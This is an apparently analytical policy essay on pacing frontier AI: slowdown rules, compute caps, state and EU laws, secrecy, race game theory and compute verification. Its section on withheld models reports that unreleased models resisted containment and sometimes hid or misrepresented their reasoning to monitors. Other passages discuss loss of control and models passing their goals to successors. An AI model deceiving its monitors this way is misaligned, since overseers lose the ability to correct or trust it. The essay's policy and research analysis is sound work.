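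The figures for this ceiling are not quite consistent. In the example, the chance of a takeover is 75% at full speed, and the ceiling should reduce it to about 40% with three companies at the frontier. If their risks were independent, three companies at 1% a month would reach 40% in about 17 months. But in the example, the dangerous period would last 18 months even without a slowdown. If a slowdown stretched it to 30 months, the ceiling would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the risk at 40%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a legislator would need to choose the length of the slowdown and the monthly ceiling together.

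### How much time the rules would buy

The AI Futures Project has used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much several of these measures would delay two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is as good as the best people at AI research and can automate it fully. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, beats leading experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

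Most of the estimates below come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The figure for the compute cap is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
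| 14-day waiting period | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on research compute | The rapid growth that follows automated research | About a year |

The waiting-period figures are medians from wide distributions, so the true delays could be much longer or shorter. They are also based on the assumption that the waits apply to every small improvement to a model and last throughout the period of fast progress, which Lifland calls generous for the longer wait. Amodei's version would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

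In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same model as Lifland. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. This supports Lifland's arithmetic but not the model itself, since both analyses would share any mistake in its assumptions.

A waiting period has a modest effect at first because researchers carry on with the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The effect grows as progress speeds up. If AI were improving at ten times the old rate, a model 60 days behind would be missing what would once have been 20 months of progress. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast therefore have less reason to oppose a waiting period, since it would have little effect if they are right.

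The estimate for the six-week pretraining delay is much smaller because nearly all the other work continues. Researchers keep running experiments and finding better methods, which the company can use when the training run starts. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang". The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. If the new model would have made them 6% faster than the old one does, going without it for 42 days would lose them about two and a half days of progress. Lifland thinks the calculation slightly underestimates the delay. The six weeks may also be worth more than the estimate suggests, because Anthropic wanted them mainly to improve security and alignment, which the calculation doesn't include.

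A cap on compute does more because it slows the experiments too. A rough calculation gives a result similar to Larsen and Dean's. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% leaves research with less than a quarter of its compute. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give for chips and spending, total compute grows 3.75-fold a year, so 15% of the new total would match the old research budget after about 13 months. The cap would have to tighten every year to keep slowing research by the same amount.

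*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the emphasis on compute with a different model. In that model, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of AI's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. The result assumes that software progress cannot drive further software progress without more compute, so it offers little evidence about the fast scenario that worries the AI Futures Project.

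Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his waiting period would add about a third of a year, and Anthropic's 14-day version about a month. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days woefully inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and dangerous levels of capability, and six 14-day waits total only 12 weeks.

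How long the United States could slow down by itself depends on its lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but thinks Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because they would have no new American models and methods to learn from. Parrack (2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*) argues that the more important advantage is in compute, which he puts at nine to one, somewhat higher than Wang's seven to one. As AI does more of the work, whoever has more chips can run more AI researchers and more AI workers. That advantage would last through a few months of slower development, provided export controls hold. Lifland, however, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which is more time than any country could gain by slowing down alone.

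### Compute caps or safety cases?

Supporters of governed development disagree most sharply over whether to limit the inputs to AI research or to judge the danger of each model. Amodei's fifth principle resembles a safety-case system, because it would let a company cross a capability threshold once its safeguards had improved enough. The AI Futures Project would start by limiting compute or the models used for research.

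The case for judging each model is strong in theory, and the AI Futures Project made it well in the summer. A fixed cap on research compute gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when the risk is higher and better AI can help with safety research. A cap also gives a company no reason to choose safer methods. If a model tried to give its successor its own goals, the company should withdraw the model and find out why it did so, because slightly slower research would not be enough. Assessors could reward a company for doing this, or for choosing less efficient designs whose reasoning people can read.

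*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that assessors cannot yet judge safety cases reliably, because nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. With so much money at stake, assessors would come under heavy pressure to accept weak arguments, and companies could go on as before with official approval. A government could also treat companies it disliked more harshly, and bias in a judgement about risk would be hard to prove. A cap that applies equally to every company leaves less room for such bias.

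Westover's other main objection would hold even if assessors could perfectly predict each model's behavior. Thieves might steal the methods for building a dangerous model from a company that had never deployed one. Stopping only at the edge of danger would also leave little time to negotiate with other countries, which have no reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company or country that slows down now is easier to believe because others can see that it is giving something up.

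Westover concedes that safety cases might hold developers back for too long, letting a rival get ahead and delaying the benefits of AI. But a cap can do that too, because it applies whether or not the next model is dangerous.

The disagreement is about how good risk assessment is today, and Westover has the better argument. A company that did not foresee its own model reaching the internet is unlikely to be able to estimate its monthly risk to the nearest percentage point. But a cap would not stop a company from deploying a model that tests had shown to be dangerous, so the government also needs the power to block deployment. Lifland expects this power to lead to contested judgements, but supports it because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's interest.

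The choice among input limits seems to matter less. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as equal to waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, the cap for its immediate effect and the waiting period for when AI does most of the research. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger prefers to block internal deployment, mainly as part of a system of risk assessments.

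Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether capability research needs to be slowed. Gan uses an economic model in which a company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator can take extra compute for safety from either of the other two uses. In the model, taking it from customers and doing most of the safety work early reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk was lower. Both results were within one percentage point of those under the best rule tested that also cut capability research.

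This is almost the opposite of Larsen and Dean's plan, which would give customers more compute. Gan's result depends on two limits in the model, one on how much service customers can lose and one on how long any capability can be delayed. The second limit prevents the regulator from choosing a delay of many years, the option Lifland thinks would help most. The result also depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured well. Still, it is a good reason to guarantee safety research a share of compute under any pace rule, because slowing down and serving more chatbot users does not make a company's next model safer.

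### What the law requires

Existing laws on frontier AI mostly regulate developers' conduct. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All of them must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and not punish staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot use the law to stop a training run or a release.

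SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations may already be too high. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. If his count includes later rounds of training, as the law's does, Anthropic could release a leading model without having to produce the report that the law requires for a new frontier model.

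The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also stop a release by ordering a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act doesn't limit the speed of development.

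The scope of the duty to report is also unclear. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a company may be unsure whether it must report a model that breaks into a system without causing such harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

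The United States has no comparable federal law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

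In his essay six weeks later, Amodei took a stronger line on all three points. He wants government agencies or licensed testers to test models, and the government to have the power to block models through a defined administrative process. He also wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, which states could exceed in most areas, and says that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. The leaked bill, its rival and Amodei's outline are all still proposals. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Members of the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses, can reintroduce the bills, but President Trump could veto them.

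California may be the first to regulate the pace of frontier AI development. On 8 December Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would combine a cap on research compute with a waiting period from 1 April 2027. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and think that, on a very optimistic view, it could provide about a year of extra time.

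They also found several ways around the cap. The limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and methods are improving so fast that a new model below that threshold can probably beat a larger one several months old. A company could do its research with the smaller model without waiting. It could also leave some of the research to start-ups that the bill doesn't cover, and count operations in whichever way made its research share look smallest. Independent checks of the compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

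## Secrecy under controlled development

A company that used the loopholes in SB 27 would continue its research by moving it to smaller models or outside firms, where the state doesn't count it. Many limits on AI create similar incentives, and strict ones could leave the public knowing less about frontier AI than it does now.

### How rules encourage concealment

A rule that applies only at release encourages developers to keep their models internal. If a company has to pass a six-month government review before it can sell a model, its staff can still use the model in the meantime. If the company expects the review to go badly, it may never apply.

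A rule based on size encourages companies to split training across several models. Under a threshold of 10^26 training operations, a company could train three specialist models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and run them together as agents. Training the whole system would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but no single model would reach the threshold. Relabelling work is even easier than splitting it. For example, a company could record capability research as customer service.

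A duty to report danger can give a company a financial reason not to look for it. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that reporting this would delay the launch at a cost of $500 million. Testing the model then has an expected cost of $100 million, while not testing it costs nothing until something goes wrong. A good law would therefore require companies to test as well as report, and preferably have someone outside the company run the test.

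Security rules give companies and officials a lawful reason to refuse questions. A developer that must guard against theft can decline to describe its training methods, and an official can classify a test result. Either may be right to do so, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether security is the real reason.

### Two kinds of secrecy

Some secrecy protects the public. Hardly anyone outside a developer needs the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks, or working instructions for such attacks. Other secrecy lets people escape oversight, as when a company hides a failed safety test from its regulator.

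One measure can do both. Suppose that each employee with access to an unreleased model has a 0.1% chance of stealing it for a foreign government and, if managers misuse it, a 2% chance of reporting them. If employees act independently, cutting access from 200 people to ten has these effects:

| Staff with access | Chance that someone steals the model | Chance that someone reports misuse |
|---|---|---|
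| 200 | 18% | 98% |
| 10 | 1% | 18% |

The individual chances are invented, but a company that restricts access for good security reasons does lose most of its potential witnesses. It should therefore give access to a few outsiders whose job is to look for problems.

### Models that stay inside the company

In 2025 *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggested that developers might cut back on public release for commercial reasons. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a model that can do their jobs may be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. The primer predicted that a growing number of advanced systems would stay internal, possibly for as long as they were in use.

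By November 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back much stronger models than the ones they sold, mainly because of safety concerns. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the models could be safely released. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to monitors. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

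The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how serious the failures were. However, there is public evidence that the models are very capable, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Withholding a model keeps it from criminals but does much less to prevent loss of control. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. A model that can deceive its monitors may be more dangerous when it is helping to train its successor than when it is answering customers' questions. If only a few companies use the strongest models, everyone else also has less chance to find the models' faults.

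Existing laws might already cover some internal use of AI systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Courts might not accept that reading, so legislators would do better to mention internal use explicitly. Regulators of dangerous pathogens and new chemicals already look at what happens before a product reaches the market.

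The primer's recommendations would make internal models visible to a few people without making them public. Developers would test a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of its own goals, before staff began using it. They would also give selected officials and cleared employees a description of its capabilities and safeguards. In exchange, a government might offer companies energy or better security.

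### Rivalry or regulation?

Commercial rivalry makes companies secretive even without government controls. A company that spent $100 million discovering a training method has reason to hide it from competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder.

Companies stay guarded even when they cooperate with outside evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, described the group's experience in July 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR was working with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on a report about the risk of losing control of AI. It had to explain in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to that risk. This ruled out open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail.

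Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. Once the group could consult more people, they raised many considerations it had missed.

Secrecy that would remain if a government repealed its controls has other causes. Companies would still keep their training methods secret, and probably any model they could not control, since releasing it could bring lawsuits and a scandal. But they might immediately release a model that an agency had blocked. By this test, rivalry and companies' own fears explain most of the secrecy in METR's account. It is unclear how much more secrecy strict limits would produce, because no country has yet tried them. Some rules also reduce secrecy, as SB 53 does by making large developers publish their safety plans.

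### The cryptography episode

A dispute over encryption, the mathematics that secures online banking and private messages, shows what secrecy under government pressure can look like. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the dispute to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough compute.

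The administration reportedly asked three companies, including Anthropic and Google, to pause their AI code-breaking work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal it. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reports that all three paused, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's nearly at a standstill from November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three did. The NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

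On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and their statement did not mention a pause.

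Withholding the methods was sensible because attackers could have used them. But neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or explained how badly they were weakened. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the online speculation that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. There was a case for silence, since naming the standards might have shown attackers where to look, but silence also left organisations unsure which of their systems were most exposed.

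Keeping a pause secret is harder to justify after 2 December. Once the NSA had issued its warning, confirming a pause would have given attackers very little new information, and it would have let Congress and independent cryptographers ask whether the pause was wise.

The secrecy apparently goes beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that this is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei considers the cooperation smart and proactive. It may well be, but outsiders cannot check whether officials blocked the most dangerous models or those of companies they disliked, and the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court. Government objections might also explain why some models went unreleased, which Mills's sources attributed to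 safety worries.

Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering stricter rules, under which researchers in AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA might see significant findings first. Seeing them first would create a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them and could exploit a weakness before anyone repaired it. Giving the findings to a civilian agency at the same time would reduce the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

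*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. She supports careful disclosure when people need time to fix their systems. But she argues that people trust codes because they have survived attempts to break them, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement endorsed this argument, which is somewhat at odds with companies' reported pauses.

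Goldwasser usefully distinguishes delaying disclosure from slowing discovery, but the distinction does not account for theft. Spies can steal a discovery that a company is keeping secret, but not one that nobody has made. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how quickly others would find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. If rivals were two years behind, a pause until most important systems had moved could prevent a lot of harm. If they were three months behind, defenders would lose most of their early warning and gain very little time.

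### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

More openness is not always safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. If it does not, the result is a disaster for everyone.

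The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with no enmity is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, while a team with full enmity considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of one. If neither knows anyone's capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, so its chance of a safe victory is 25%. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would win about 51% of the time, but only 49% of those wins would be safe, so its chance of a safe victory would fall slightly below 25%. Adding a point of safety doesn't help either. The two choices of 0.5 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

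If both teams know both capabilities, the team that is behind drops all its precautions, because it has nothing to lose. The leader's safety level can then be no higher than its lead, so a team that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The average gap between two random numbers from zero to one is a third, so the average risk is 67%, up from 50% when the teams knew nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, calls this dynamic a race to the bottom on safety.

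Solving the model for two teams with full enmity gives these average risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The risks are lower in the last column because skill matters more there and cutting corners matters less. Adding teams raises the risk. With five teams, full enmity and a maximum of one, the risk is 80% even if the teams know nothing.

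*Racing to the precipice* describes the effect of information as surprising, but the effect depends on what developers know at the start. They already know a good deal about their own models, so the middle row is the more realistic starting point. From there, learning a rival's capability adds nothing to the average risk in one column and about eight percentage points in the other. It can even lower the risk if enmity is weaker. With half the enmity and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk falls from 78% to 67% when each team can see the other's capability.

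An experiment provides some support for the idea that being behind is dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' positions in a simplified race affected how safely they chose to develop AI. Unsafe development was attractive when it offered a chance to catch up, despite substantial risk to the participants themselves. They had much less at stake than a company or a state would, but the result fits the model's description of a desperate laggard.

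Hidden capabilities can be dangerous too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In that model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is plausible, because a company has less reason to hold back if it cannot see whether its rival is holding back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose only once, so they cannot develop that kind of restraint.

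### Total research transparency

Cotra's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports the research rules in Plan A, which would let anyone see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run the same experiments as researchers. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

Cotra thinks openness would make AI much easier to govern. Outside scientists could follow up an unexpected clue without first persuading a company that it was relevant. Once people agreed that a practice was dangerous, they could check who was still doing it. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at spotting violations, since they have the expertise and the motive. It would also be much harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model.

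The policy has large drawbacks, which Cotra acknowledges. It would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China. Protecting the weights stops people from copying a finished model, but they could still use the published methods to train a similar one. This risk would grow as better chips and algorithms made training cheaper, and small groups might eventually manage what only a giant company can afford today. Plan A's controls on compute would therefore have to hold for many years.

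The two arguments are partly about different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot make them more careful. Under Plan A, people would also see how rivals develop AI, and governments could ban what they found dangerous. If governments could enforce those bans, the leader would no longer have to cut its precautions to match a reckless competitor.

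Without enforcement, transparency could make matters worse, because laggards could copy the leader's methods and narrow the gap. In the race model, when each team knows both teams' capabilities, lowering the maximum capability from two to one raises the average risk from 42% to 67%. If an agreement collapsed after several years of shared research, the parties might be in a closer race than the one they had agreed to stop.

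Enforceable limits should therefore come before full transparency. Until then, developers could report the capabilities of their internal models to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would learn what it needed without revealing to trailing companies exactly how far behind they were. This would work only if the regulator could keep the information secret and was accountable for how it used it.

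### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

Cotra expects governments will probably have to settle for less than total transparency and rely on third-party audits. Audits can miss things that employees know, so whistleblowers also matter. The public learned about the withheld models at Anthropic and OpenAI largely because staff and other insiders talked to a journalist. Their disclosures were useful, but regulators cannot examine a model or its test results through an anonymous account in the press.

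A protected channel to a regulator would be better than public disclosure, because a worried employee could hand over technical evidence without publishing anything that would help an attacker. SB 53 already forbids large developers from punishing staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Protection should also cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, since the law will often be behind the technology, and should extend to contractors and evaluators.

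Secrecy rules can undermine whistleblowing. If the NSA required clearances for cryptography research and classified the results, a researcher who exposed a reckless decision could face prosecution as well as dismissal. Any such rule should let cleared researchers complain lawfully to named officials outside the NSA, including members of Congress. Whistleblowing will also become less reliable as AI does more of the research, because fewer employees will see what happens.

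Embedded evaluators can make up for some of those lost witnesses. Their job is to look for problems, and they don't depend on the company for a promotion. But access is not enough if they cannot discuss what they find. In METR's first embedded exercise, a single employee tested a company's defences for three weeks and had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with a manager. Someone in that position has no colleague to catch a mistake or suggest a better question.

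A company should be able to remove details that would help a thief or an attacker from a published report, but it should not have the final say over what is removed. An agency with security-cleared technical staff could read the full version and settle disputes. Evaluators should also be free to publish their overall conclusion, including any finding that the company withheld information they needed.

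## Defection, verification and enforcement

Outside evaluators can check whether a company keeps to a limit that its government has set. When rival governments agree to a limit, no court has authority over them, and each has to worry about defection, which means breaking the limit to gain an advantage over those who keep it. How closely they need to watch one another depends on how much a government can expect to gain by cheating.

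### Two race games

Suppose two states each decide whether to restrain frontier AI or race. If both restrain it, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and take greater risks. A state that restrains its developers while the other races gets 0. The kind of game they are in depends on the payoff for racing while the other state restrains its developers.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
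|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in one game, 5 in the other | 2 |

Suppose each state earns 4 points if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone earns 3 and one that shows restraint alone earns 0. Each state then does best by copying the other. If p is the probability that the other state shows restraint, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but a state that is only 60% sure of its rival's restraint will race, and a rival that expects this will race too.

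If racing alone earns 5 points, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any value of p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state always does better by racing, although both end up with 2 points instead of the 4 they could have had.

Inspection can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose that a state caught cheating in the prisoner's dilemma receives only 1 point, because the other state retaliates. If d is the probability of detection, cheating on a partner who complies is worth 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d. That is less than the 4 points for complying when d is above 25%, so inspectors could miss most cheating and still deter it.

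The 25% figure applies only if the partner complies. At a detection rate of 50%, racing alone is worth 3 points, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the trust dilemma, and each state has to be two-thirds sure that the other will comply. Certain detection lowers that threshold only to 40% if it comes too late to help the victim, who still gets 0 points. If certain detection comes early enough for the victim to restart its own programme and get 2 points, restraint is the better choice whenever the partner has any chance of complying. An agreement therefore needs detection to be fast as well as likely.

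### Is the real race a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an American race to superintelligence would be self-defeating. They start from two assumptions that supporters of the race already hold, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. If that is true, rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Winning the race might also be little better than losing it, because an AI that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow democracy at home.

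Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint while the other side races. The published table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts the text. With the payoffs in the text, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other side also shows restraint is above one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect and still make restraint the better choice.

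The result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose, on the earlier scale, that winning safely is worth 6 points and losing control of the AI is worth 0. A state that expects an even chance of keeping control values racing alone at 3 points and faces a trust dilemma. If it puts the chance at five in six, racing alone is worth 5 points and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The switch comes at two-thirds. Much of the disagreement about which game states face is therefore about how hard AI is to control.

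Katzke and Futerman give an example that weakens their own case. In it, the United States is 90% confident that it can control superintelligence, but sees a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. A state that cares only about survival would build it, because the 10% risk of losing control is smaller than the 20% risk that China goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure of China's restraint, a much higher bar than one-ninth.

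People also disagree about the chance of keeping control of AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that loss of control is more likely than not under race conditions. Leaders who agree with him are probably in a trust dilemma. But one state with the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to start a race, and a president who expects to command the winning AI may value victory more than the country does. Safety research could make an agreement less stable, because a state that becomes more confident of controlling its AI has more to gain from racing. Treaty designers would be unwise to assume that nobody wants to cheat.

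### Counting chips and checking their work

Verification means checking that a party keeps to a limit rather than taking its word for it. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies compute as one of the most promising things to check, because developers cannot build frontier AI without it. States could track where chips go, or redesign them so that outsiders can monitor and control their use.

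Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the United States and China could post inspectors at the factories and send every new chip to a licensed data centre. Existing chips would be harder to find. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of them. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and sellers have records of where they sent the rest.

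Smuggling makes that estimate look optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total of roughly two million. To keep the untraced share to 1.5%, or 30,000, investigators would have to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips, even if every legal one was where it should be.

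Beijing may be able to account for smuggled chips if most are in large Chinese data centres, since it could order the owners to declare them. Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where all the chips are. It could then want a deal and tell the truth about the missing chips, but still fail to convince Washington. He favours either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

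Inspectors who find a chip still cannot tell whether it is serving customers or training a new model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check. In rough outline, engineers put a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster of chips and the outside world. The tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. Auditors keep the fingerprints while the company keeps the data. Later, the auditors pick some fingerprints and demand the data behind them, and the company cannot hand over a doctored version because the fingerprints would not match.

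*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, describes how auditors would then rerun a random sample of the recorded work in a facility with no network connection. If an approved model reproduces the recorded answer from the recorded question, the chips were probably serving customers as the company said. Sampling reduces the computation needed for the audit. If 1% of the records came from forbidden work, a random check of 300 would find at least one such record 95% of the time, provided that the taps had captured all the work and the rerun exposed every false record.

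*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years. They would need purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides trust to analyse records without leaking them. Kokotajlo estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion to develop and make, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre, costs the largest developers could easily afford.

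But the equipment is far from ready. The hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which covers a single rack of chips, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of one such tap, Amodo identified 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs and rated only four as active. Most of the others had not started or were not on track. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists basic open questions, such as whether a fibre-optic signal stays strong enough after engineers split it and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time.

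States could start by sending inspectors to confirm that AI chips are switched off and cold. Kokotajlo points out that they could do this today, but the chips could not be used to serve customers while idle. He thinks a crash programme to build monitored data centres would take six to 18 months.

Amodo recommends combining technical checks with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Even weak methods can add up to a useful chance of detection if they fail independently. Three methods that each had a 10% chance of exposing a cheat would together have a 27% chance. That is just above the 25% needed to deter cheating on a compliant partner in the prisoner's dilemma.

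### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors have to see enough to establish that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they put its security at risk. Katzke and Futerman apply this to AI. In the race games, mutual restraint is worth 2 points more than a mutual race, so if inspection exposed secrets worth more than 2 points to each state, both would rather race.

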